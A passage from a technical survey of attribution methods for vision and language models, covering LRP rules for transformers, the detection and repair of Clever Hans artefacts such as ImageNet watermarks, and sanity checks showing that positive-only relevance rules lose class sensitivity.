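| Value-only | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

The value-only rule was clearly closer than AttnLRP to leave-one-out on SST, but the two were almost level on IMDB. The deletion results were mixed. The researchers suggest that longer texts contain more related words, which would make removing a single word less informative.

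They also applied the value-only rule to subsets of the layers and concluded that most of the benefit came from changing the middle and later ones. This holds for SST, where changing only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than changing all twelve. But it does not hold for IMDB, where changing the last three layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21 and changing the first seven raised it to 0.30.

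Leave-one-out scores also depend on how a token is removed. In the two-token example, masking the first token leaves all the attention on the second, so the output rises from 5 to 8 and the first token's score is −3. The second token's score is 1. Setting the values to zero while keeping the attention weights gives scores of 3 and 2, which match the value-only result. Masking compares each value with the values that would replace it in the average, and neither LRP rule makes that comparison in this example.

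These results support AttnLRP for models with gated or routed feed-forward layers, such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral. For standard image transformers, the rule for the linear layers matters more. The value-only rule has a clear advantage only for BERT, and only when single words are removed from short texts.

### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so a transformer also needs information about their positions. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers left this information out of the map, which explains the missing relevance described earlier. The paper instead treats each input as a pair of a token and its position.

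Some networks add a position vector P to the token's content vector E before the first block. The new rule divides the relevance of the sum in proportion to the two terms:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

The calculation is done separately for each vector entry. Other networks, including LLaMA, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these rotary encodings, the relevance of the rotation is the average of the relevances of the rotated query and key. Computing this average requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it cannot be combined with the value-only rule.

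The final map adds up only the positive relevance from the content, the positions and all the layers. This step does not conserve relevance, although the propagation rules do. For example, if an entry has a content value of −0.9, a position value of 1 and a relevance of 0.1, the rule assigns a relevance of −0.9 to the content and 1 to the position. The map includes only the 1, which is ten times the original relevance.

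In a perturbation test on film reviews with LLaMa 2-7B, this method scored 0.796 and AttnLRP scored 0.779 (higher is better). Without separate positive relevance totals for each layer, the method scored 0.759, so its advantage on this test depends on those totals and not just on including positions.

On the image transformer DeiT, the new method did better in all three model sizes when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, scoring 50.1 on the smallest model compared with 43.8 for AttnLRP. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, it did worse in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Agreement with object outlines improved by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

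Maps of positional relevance alone scored close to AttnLRP on the language tests and looked more complete on photographs. *Revisiting LRP* takes this as a sign that positions carry distinct information about shape and structure. The result on photographs may have a simpler explanation. Each position receives a share of its token's relevance, so the map would highlight important tokens even if their exact positions did not matter. Showing positional relevance separately would also be safer, because a position vector is the same for every picture and so contains no evidence from the pixels.

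### Windowed and hybrid networks

AttnLRP has no rules for networks that restrict attention to windows or merge tokens as they go. Nishankar and colleagues cover these networks by breaking their operations down into four types:

| Type | Examples | HiLRP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, merging of patches | γ rule, usually with γ = 0.25 |
| Product of two activations | QKᵀ, AV | Treat one factor as fixed |
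| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, LayerNorm | Treat the divisor or gate as fixed |
| Reordering | Windows, shifts, splitting into heads | Copy the relevance to its original place |

Merging patches, for example, consists of joining four neighbouring tokens end to end, which only reorders numbers, and then applying an ordinary linear layer. Every rule conserves relevance apart from biases and small constants, so any sequence of these operations does too. A new type of operation needs one new rule and no changes to the existing ones.

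HiLRP uses the value-only rule for attention because that rule preserves more relevance than AttnLRP's softmax rule (82% of the total versus 29% in the researchers' comparison). However, the softmax rule located objects better on the image transformer ViT-B, so the choice depends on whether the user needs attributions with a meaningful sum or a map that locates objects well.

The implementation also stops if any normalisation layer runs without its special rule. This safeguard is useful because software libraries often define several variants of the same layer, and a single missed variant would reduce the relevance sum to zero without an error message.

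For a check that does not depend on conservation, Nishankar and colleagues compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for regions of 50 images. The rank correlations, each uncertain by about 0.06, were:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

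HiLRP and Grad-CAM performed about equally well on Swin-T and PVT-v2. Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT-B2 because the model's form of attention leaves no suitable feature map at the end.

The localisation results are less informative. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 97 per cent of images, compared with 55 per cent for Grad-CAM. But SmoothGrad reached 92 per cent, and even the AttnLRP maps that failed the earlier conservation check reached 93 per cent. The objects were large and central, and a central blob drawn without using the image beat every method on two other localisation measures.

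HiLRP has no suitable rule for MobileViT-v2, which normalises over the whole image, and it performed worse on that model than almost every other method. On EfficientViT-B2, relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero, so the conservation check has to use the same γ as the final map.

### DAVE: splitting the derivative

LRP rules for transformers produce a map in one backward pass, but the patch grid can remain. DAVE, the method of Wróbel and colleagues, removes it by averaging over moved copies of the picture, after first simplifying the derivative. It describes each layer as a transformation L(X) that depends on the input X and then acts on it:

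F(X) = L(X)X + B

Here B is the bias. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

DF = L(X) + (DL(X))X

The first part is the transformation that the layer applied to this input. The second part, the variation, is how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE drops the variation because it can greatly amplify small disturbances.

The GELU activation, for example, multiplies x by a gate Φ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 1, the gate is 0.84 and the variation is 0.24, so the full derivative is 1.08. DAVE keeps only the 0.84. Multiplying this by the input gives exactly the layer's output.

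For attention, L(X) consists of the current attention weights and the fixed projections that produce the values and the output. For normalisation, it contains the current standard deviation. Treating all of these as constants gives the value-only rule again, combined with the basic rule in the linear layers. DAVE's first stage is therefore close to existing LRP methods, and the averaging is its main addition:

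1. Rotate the picture by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and mirror it half the time. Add random noise.
2. Run the altered copy through the network, and run the backward pass with the attention weights, gates and standard deviations held constant.
3. Undo the movement on the result, so that it lines up with the original picture.
4. Repeat with new copies, average the results and multiply by the original picture.

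Averaging over shifts removes the grid because the grid stays in place when the picture moves. Suppose a row of the map has the grid pattern 4, 0, 4, 0. After the picture moves by one pixel and the method undoes the movement, the pattern becomes 0, 4, 0, 4, and the two patterns average to 2, 2, 2, 2. Evidence that moves with the object lines up in every copy, so averaging preserves it. A shift of a tenth of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels, more than the width of a patch, so the shifts cover the whole cycle of the grid.

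The noise is stronger than the word "small" in the paper suggests. For standard transformers, each copy is

(1 − t) · picture + √(1 − (1 − t)²) · noise

with t between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.5, the picture has half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. Networks of this kind usually receive pixel values scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, so the noise in such a copy is stronger than the picture. The finished map therefore describes the network's behaviour over a wide range of altered pictures, not just the original.

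### DAVE's results

Wróbel and colleagues tested localisation in two ways. The grid pointing game arranges four pictures of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measures the share of positive attribution for one class that falls on the correct picture. A map with evenly spread attribution would score 25 per cent. The energy measure uses a single picture and is the share of positive attribution inside the box around the object. The paper's main text instead defines the grid measure by the position of the highest score, but the appendix gives the formula for the share.

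| Network | Grid, DAVE | Grid, best other method | Energy, DAVE | Energy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.19% | 58.40% | 78.60% | 80.82% |
| DeiT-B | 63.52% | 55.47% | 82.23% | 79.62% |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.76% | 53.84% | 82.43% | 81.94% |
| DINO-B | 51.33% | 49.99% | 83.38% | 82.26% |

DAVE's largest gain was on DeiT-III in the grid test, where AttnLRP was the next best. On ViT-B, it scored below Chefer-LRP, an older method that combines relevance with attention maps, on the energy measure. The grid test is more useful than the energy measure for finding artefacts, because a map that doesn't depend on the class cannot do well on it. However, the grid's four separate pictures with clear borders are an easier case than several objects in one scene.

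The method used 50 copies for each map, since more copies did not improve the scores. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map takes about 50 times as much computation as one from a single-pass method such as HiLRP.

The score tables contain only the complete method, so they do not separate the effect of dropping the variation from that of the averaging. The paper shows the intermediate stages only as pictures. SmoothGrad scored 31.48 per cent on DeiT-III's grid test, so averaging ordinary gradients over noise is not enough. But SmoothGrad does not move the input image, and AttnLRP was tested without averaging over moved copies. Averaging its maps over the same 50 copies would be a fairer comparison.

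### Does the dropped variation contain evidence?

The variation includes more than noise. Suppose a cue feature controls how much attention a second feature, with a value of 10, receives. With the cue, the attention weight is 0.9 and the output is 9. Without it, the weight is 0.1 and the output is 1. DAVE holds the weight constant, so it attributes all 9 to the second feature and none to the cue, even though removing the cue eliminates most of the output.

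Wróbel and colleagues say that averaging restores stable changes in the transformation. Averaging can adjust the second feature's score, because the attention weight differs between copies. But if the cue acts only through the attention weight, its score is zero in every copy, and so is the average. Dropping the variation can therefore discard real dependence on the cue. In an actual transformer, most pixels also contribute to the values, so a cue would usually receive some relevance, though not for its effect on attention.

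Deletion tests suggest that the loss is limited for image classifiers. The researchers removed pixels in order of increasing score, which should lower the class probability early if DAVE had missed important cues. On ViT-B and DeiT-III, the probability fell more slowly with DAVE's ranking than with any other method's. The nearly equal scores of the two attention rules on ViT-B-16 also suggest a limited loss. But the rules' scores differ more on LLaMa 2 and Mixtral, so the loss may not be limited for language models, where the gates and attention weights that DAVE holds constant appear to carry much more of the evidence.

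## When the model really uses the artefact

The corrections described so far mostly change the attribution map. They suit patterns that come from a cancelled distractor, the architecture or the backward pass. A data artefact that the model really uses needs a different remedy, because the map is correct and the problem is in the model.

Watermarks in ImageNet are a well-documented example. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, found one watermark on many photographs labelled "garbage truck" and two on photographs labelled "carton", one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters. These watermarks had high relevance in LRP maps of VGG-16. Filtering them out of the maps would not change the network's weights, so the Chinese watermark could still push a photograph of something else towards "carton", but the maps would no longer warn users about it.

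Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault either, because the test photographs contain the same watermarks. Accuracy can even fall after a successful repair, since the model loses a cue that worked on the test set.

### Finding the artefact by clustering maps

ImageNet has more than a million training images, too many for anyone to inspect one map at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues had introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in 2019 to sort maps into groups, and Anders and colleagues extended it to rank whole classes:

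1. Compute an LRP map for every training image in a class.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use these links to form clusters.
3. Score the class by how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside each one.
4. Look at the clusters in the highest-scoring classes and decide which ones show a data artefact.

The researchers checked this ranking by hand on the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 others. A high score was a good sign of a data artefact, but a low score did not rule one out. The most distinct cluster does not always contain the artefact. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the artefact, men's bare upper bodies, appeared in the third.

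Searching the network's hidden activations for unusual images is less effective. In one experiment, researchers put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10. An outlier search did little better than chance at finding them, because these pictures also contained aeroplanes and so did not stand out. The same search worked perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other things mislabelled as aeroplanes. SpRAy can also miss a learned cue, as it did for one class of coloured digits where the colour clearly misled the network.

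### Adding the artefact everywhere or projecting it out

Anders and colleagues propose a repair called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which assumes that the data artefact shifts a hidden layer's activations in one direction. To estimate this direction, they train a linear classifier on the activations of images from one class to distinguish images with the artefact from images without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v. Using only one class helps keep differences between classes out of the estimate.

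The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images from all classes, or adds its direction to their hidden activations, and then continues training. The artefact no longer indicates any particular class, so the continued training discourages the network from using it.

The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations a with

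h(a) = a − v · vᵀ(a − z)

where z is the average activation of images without the artefact. The term vᵀ(a − z) measures how far the image lies from that average along v. The step subtracts exactly this amount and leaves every direction at right angles to v unchanged.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, with average activations z = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). An image with a watermark has activations (5, 5), which differ from the average by (3, 4). The distance along v is 3·0.6 + 4·0.8 = 5, so the step subtracts 5v = (3, 4). This returns the activations to (2, 1), so the later layers receive no trace of the watermark.

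### What the first experiments found

Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits, giving a fifth of the images of one digit a distinctive colour. When they coloured every test image the same way, some networks' accuracy fell from about 99 per cent to 10 per cent. After further training with the colour spread across all digits, accuracy on the coloured images was close to normal.

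The results on ImageNet were mixed. The researchers continued training VGG-16 on 100 classes, with and without the repair, and then added each artefact to every validation image. A-ClArC clearly helped with the Chinese watermark and with a jigsaw pattern that had become a strong cue for "jigsaw puzzle". It made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark, because adding that watermark barely affected predictions even without the repair. High relevance on a data artefact therefore does not show how much the artefact would harm predictions on other images.

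For P-ClArC, the researchers added v to the hidden activations and checked whether the projection restored the predictions. In one test, v represented mannequin heads, which often appear in photographs labelled "stole", a kind of shawl. Adding v lowered the average scaled score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection raised it to 0.87. This test is partly circular because it adds and removes the same vector, so it would give a similar result if v represented something else.

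The attribution maps are better evidence that v matched the artefact. In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs, coloured plasters appear only next to one kind of benign mole. After projection in a late layer, relevance moved from the plasters to the moles. But all the photographs labelled "stole" that had rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples gave no way to separate the corners from the garment. Projection in a late layer reduced the relevance of the stole and increased that of the corners.

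A direction estimated from one class may also fail on another. A network trained to classify faces as male or female used shirt collars as a cue for "male". The researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men, and the projection suppressed collars in those pictures but not reliably in pictures of women. Overall accuracy fell.

### When projection harms useful features

P-ClArC leaves useful features intact only if they all lie at right angles to v. In the two-neuron example, suppose stripes add 2 to the first neuron, so that a clean image of a striped animal has activations of (4, 1). Its distance from the average along v is 1.2, and the projection changes its activations to (3.28, 0.04). If the class score is the sum of the two activations, the projection reduces the stripes' contribution from 2 to 0.32.

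*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses partly by hurdles. Suppressing hurdles can also suppress stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses. A cue that misleads for one class may also be valid evidence for another, so even a perfect estimate of v would not make it safe to apply the projection to every image.

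A poor estimate of v adds to the harm. A linear classifier's weights depend on what it has to cancel as well as on the signal. Bareeva and colleagues compared two estimates of v, the classifier's weights and a pattern based on covariance, with the actual change in activations when they added an artefact to an image. On synthetic birds, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.10 for the weights and 0.82 for the pattern. On skin photographs, it was 0.34 and 0.62.

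The reactive version, R-ClArC, applies the projection only when it seems necessary. It first runs the network normally and checks a condition, such as whether the predicted class is associated with the artefact or whether a separate detector finds the artefact in the image. If the condition holds, it reruns the later layers with the projection.

The table shows results for the ISIC photographs, where the researchers corrected for plasters, pen marks and light reflections. The reactive version here required both conditions. Relevance is the share of LRP attribution that fell on the artefacts.

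| Network | Clean accuracy, uncorrected | Clean accuracy, always projecting | Clean accuracy, reactive | Relevance, uncorrected | Relevance, always projecting | Relevance, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 18.3% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 9.5% |

The reactive version preserved almost all the accuracy on clean images but reduced the artefacts' relevance only slightly. It can also fail to apply the correction when it is needed. When the researchers added a reflection to every test image, VGG-16's accuracy was 20.1 per cent without correction, 56.8 per cent with constant projection and 27.4 per cent with the reactive version. Accuracy was 47.7 per cent when the correction depended only on the predicted class, so also requiring a positive result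 from the detector removed much of the benefit.

Lower relevance on an artefact does not prove that the model is fixed. In another test, the researchers added a green box to a third of the training images of one bird species and labelled those images as another species. In VGG-16, the reactive version cut the relevance on the box from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent, but accuracy on images with the box stayed at 27.3 per cent.

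### Training the model to ignore the artefact

Another approach adds the attribution map to the training objective. If mᵢ is 1 for features that the model should ignore and 0 for the rest, the loss can take the form

loss = classification error + λ · Σᵢ mᵢRᵢ²

where Rᵢ is the attribution of feature i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. "Right for the Right Reasons", a method from 2017, penalises attributions in unwanted regions in this way. Someone has to mark those regions first.

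The penalty can only correct a dependence that the attribution method detects. With gradient×input, for example, a black watermark always has an attribution of zero, so the penalty is also zero and the model can keep using the watermark. The penalty can also suppress a weight that the model needs. In the earlier glare example, penalising the second pixel's attribution would push its weight towards zero, and the model could no longer cancel the glare.

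Penalising attribution to the artefact during training does not guarantee that the model stops using it, even if the attribution method was accurate beforehand. Anders and colleagues cite research that manipulated models to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing their predictions. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by changing the map while the model still relies on the artefact.

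*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, training for stable Integrated Gradients attributions, on handwritten digits with an irrelevant block above or below each digit. The method reduced a measure of reliance on the block only from 3.60 to 3.42, while accuracy fell from 99.2 to 94.1 per cent. It does not specify which region to ignore, so the result is weak evidence about penalties that specify one.

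RR-ClArC, another member of the ClArC family, applies the penalty in a hidden layer and needs no marked pixels. Its basic form adds

λ · (vᵀ∇ₐf)²

to the loss, where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the hidden activations. The penalty is zero when a small step along the artefact's direction has no effect on the output. It therefore measures the model's sensitivity directly, but it still depends on an accurate v. Users can also switch off the penalty for classes in which the feature is valid evidence.

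### A comparison of five repairs

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and three other methods under difficult conditions. They used five image collections, each with two classes and one misleading cue:

- **Squares:** the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
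- **CelebA Smiling:** the task is to recognise smiles, and the cue is the opacity of a watermark.
- **CelebA Blond:** the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to find breast cancer in tissue, and the cue is the colour tint that distinguishes two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the cue is their size.

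Each of the first four datasets had two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98 per cent of images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half the images of one class and almost none of the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest combination of class and cue appeared in eight training images and two validation images. Follicles had 1,507 images and kept its natural proportions.

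The methods need different kinds of labels. A group label records both the class of an image and whether the cue is present.

| Method | How it changes the model | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | Group labels for the balanced set: 32 images here, or 372 for Follicles |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups it handles worst | Group labels for every training and validation image |
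| P-ClArC | Projects out the cue, then fine-tunes the later layers | Examples of one class with and without the cue; as few as eight in the rarer set |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue | The same as P-ClArC |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered images to the training data | No group labels, but a verdict on each altered image, with four per original |

The first four methods also used group labels on the validation images to choose their settings. CFKD instead alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the model responded to the wrong feature, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. For 1,000 images, the teacher makes about 4,000 of these judgements.

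The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones. The methods received correct group labels. The last row is the mean over all nine versions, calculated from the study's figures.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
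| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was the best method on six of the nine versions, but it had information that the other methods lacked, because a network trained on balanced data stood in for the human teacher. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it. CFKD needed the most computation, and when it failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, the researchers could not find out why.

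DFR performed poorly partly because of how it was tested. Its designers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison equal. The network usually classified those images perfectly already, so there was little error left to learn from.

P-ClArC gained less than RR-ClArC on average, but it improved accuracy on every version and took only a minute or two to fine-tune. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the training data, and small changes in its settings could alter the result drastically.

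### When nobody has labelled the artefact

Correct group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy. It gave nearly perfect labels for Squares but no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of CelebA Blond. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20 per cent of the images in one of the rare groups had the correct cue label. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to outline the clusters by eye. In Camelyon17, SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by a black bar at the edge instead of by the hospitals' colours.

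P-ClArC still improved accuracy with these labels on all five versions where they were usable, but RR-ClArC reduced accuracy on Follicles from the uncorrected network's 72.5 per cent to 68.8 per cent.

The very small validation groups also made it hard to choose settings. With only two images in a rare group, a setting can score well by luck, and this becomes more likely the more settings one tries. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, projection after layer 6 worked best on the test data, but projection after layer 1 scored best on the validation images. Someone repairing a model with so little data may gain more from collecting more validation images of the rare combinations than from trying more settings.

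### Editing the layer responsible

Yang and colleagues propose a repair that can work from a single image and a cleaned copy of it. They treat a layer as a table that turns an input k into an output Wk. The edit changes the weights W so that the input from the image with the artefact produces the output that the cleaned copy would give:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is a column of numbers that an optimiser chooses, and C summarises the layer's usual inputs. Multiplying by C⁻¹ directs the change away from common inputs. For example, if C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1), so almost all of the change goes to the weights for the second entry, which ordinary images hardly use.

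To choose which layer to edit, the method applies Integrated Gradients along the path from the image with the artefact to the cleaned copy. Each layer's attributions add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. The method weights each layer's attributions by the direction of the possible edit and edits the layer with the largest result. It repeats this until the outputs for the two images are close enough or the loss of accuracy reaches a set limit.

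To test the repair, the researchers added an irrelevant pattern to some training images of one CIFAR-10 class. A repaired network should recognise images of that class equally well with and without the pattern.

| Method | Cleaned images | Overall accuracy | Affected class, without pattern | Affected class, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | – | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% |
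| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.4% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Editing the last layer | 1 | 93.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Editing the chosen layer | 1 | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Editing the chosen layer | 20 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

P-ClArC almost closed the gap between the last two columns, but only by making the network fail on the whole class. Editing closed the gap without this failure. With one cleaned image, the gap was 2.2 percentage points when the last layer was always edited and 1.9 when attributions guided the choice of layer, so most of the improvement came from the editing itself. Guidance helped more on skin photographs with coloured patches, where it reduced the gap from 4.5 points to 1.5.

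The main requirement is a cleaned copy that differs from the original only in the artefact. For the skin photographs, the researchers covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Removing a hospital's colour tint would be harder, and it is unclear what a cleaned copy would be when the cue is a person's gender.

### Correcting the map or the model

Altering the suspicious region and checking whether the output changes helps to show which kind of correction is needed. Some methods belong partly to both columns below. For example, register tokens produce cleaner maps by changing the network.

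| | Correcting the map | Correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show more clearly what the model depends on | Stop the model from depending on a data artefact |
| Effect on predictions | None, if the network stays the same | Changes them, sometimes for clean images too |
| Cost | From one backward pass to thousands of network runs per map | Labelled or cleaned examples, usually some retraining, and a new round of testing |
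| Main risk | Hiding real evidence, including signs of a faulty model | Removing useful features, or leaving the fault in place behind a cleaner map |

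## Checking that a correction kept the evidence

A correction that removes an artefact from an attribution map can also remove real evidence, and the loss isn't visible in the cleaner map. The usual tests check whether the map still depends on the class, on the network's weights and on the pixels that control the output. Each test has biases that can give a bad correction a good score.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

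Under the z+ rule, a layer's relevance equals the relevance of the layer above multiplied by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that this product approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. A rank-one matrix turns every vector it multiplies into a multiple of the same vector. The finished map then has the same pattern whichever class the backward pass starts from, and only its strength or sign can differ.

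Suppose two classes start the backward pass with relevances of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer multiplies them by the matrix [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]:

| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the two entries to a fifth of its previous size. After three layers the maps are almost identical, but the total relevance is still 1, so a conservation check would not reveal the problem.

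The proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A convolution that covers one position at a time mixes channels but not positions, so the relevance converges separately at each position. Overlapping convolutions spread the effect across the image more slowly. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, seven multiplications were enough to reach a single direction, within rounding error.

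Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] also conserves relevance, but after three layers it gives (4.5, −3.5) for one class and (−3.5, 4.5) for the other. The classes stay far apart, though the sum of absolute values grows from 1 to 8. So the negative relevance that makes a map noisy also helps keep it class-specific.

### Three tests of convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested for this convergence on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50:

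1. Compute one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class, and compare them.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down, and compare each new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed this test in 2018.
3. Start the backward pass from two random relevance vectors instead of a class, and measure their cosine similarity at each layer on the way down.

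The class and weight tests used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On VGG-16, the methods fell into two groups. In the first, the maps for the correct and random classes had a similarity very close to 1, and the maps barely changed even when the weight randomisation extended to the convolutional layers. In the second, the similarity between classes ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. The weight test divided the methods the same way on ResNet-50. With random relevance vectors, all but one of the failing methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

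| Method | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Fails | Every matrix is non-negative |
| αβ rule with α = 2 | Fails | The negative entries are too weak to stop the convergence |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Fails | One direction dominates the learned matrices |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Rectified Gradient | Fails | The backward pass discards negative or low values at every ReLU |
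| Basic LRP rule | Passes | It equals gradient×input, whose matrices keep their negative entries |
| DeepLIFT | Passes | Positive and negative relevance affect each other |

The αβ rule with α = 5 was the exception. It converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps. The explanation for PatternAttribution is based on measurements of one set of patterns, not on a proof.

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but in each linear layer its positive relevance comes from both positive weights times the positive relevance above and negative weights times the negative relevance above. When the researchers removed this exchange between positive and negative relevance, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that the exchange keeps DeepLIFT from converging.

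Class insensitivity is hard to notice in ordinary photographs. Most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, so a map that highlights that object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues add that this insensitivity may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of a disease that affects the whole brain. It matters much more when a picture contains evidence for competing classes.

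### Do mixed rules and contrastive maps solve the problem?

Using the basic rule near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers solves part of the problem. On VGG-16, the maps produced this way changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. But the relevance began to converge as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. The late layers could change how bright a region was, but not which details stood out within it.

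This is compatible with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, in which mixed maps highlighted the correct animal. These maps are weaker evidence about whether the ears or whiskers mattered for "Persian cat", because they would show the same fine details for another cat breed.

The mixed rules did not prevent convergence across the whole picture on ResNet-50. Before its final layer, this network averages each feature over all positions, so the backward pass gives every position the same starting gradient. The convolutions it reaches next work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few overlapping windows can mix the entire picture. The study covered α = 1 and α = 2 but not the γ rule, which needs its own test because it approaches the z+ rule as γ increases.

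Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes. It scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. In the example above, with only two classes, the subtraction gives (0.008, −0.008), which becomes (0.008, 0). The result now depends on the class, but it comes from less than 1 per cent of the original relevance. Rescaling the map for display makes this small remainder, and any rounding errors, look like a strong signal.

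Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts earlier, at the final fully connected layer. It runs the positive-only rule once with the layer's weights and once with their signs reversed, and passes down the difference. The layers below then receive negative relevance too, but their matrices are still non-negative. Sixt and colleagues conclude that adding fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive to the class again. Both contrastive methods can show which region favours one class over another, but neither restores the details that the lower layers have merged.

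### The limits of weight randomisation

Weight randomisation can reveal a map that doesn't depend on the network, but it is a poor way to rank maps that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with a test that covers image regions with blurred patches, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored worse than the gradient methods on the randomisation test but clearly better on the blurring test.

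One reason is that structural similarity rewards noise. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

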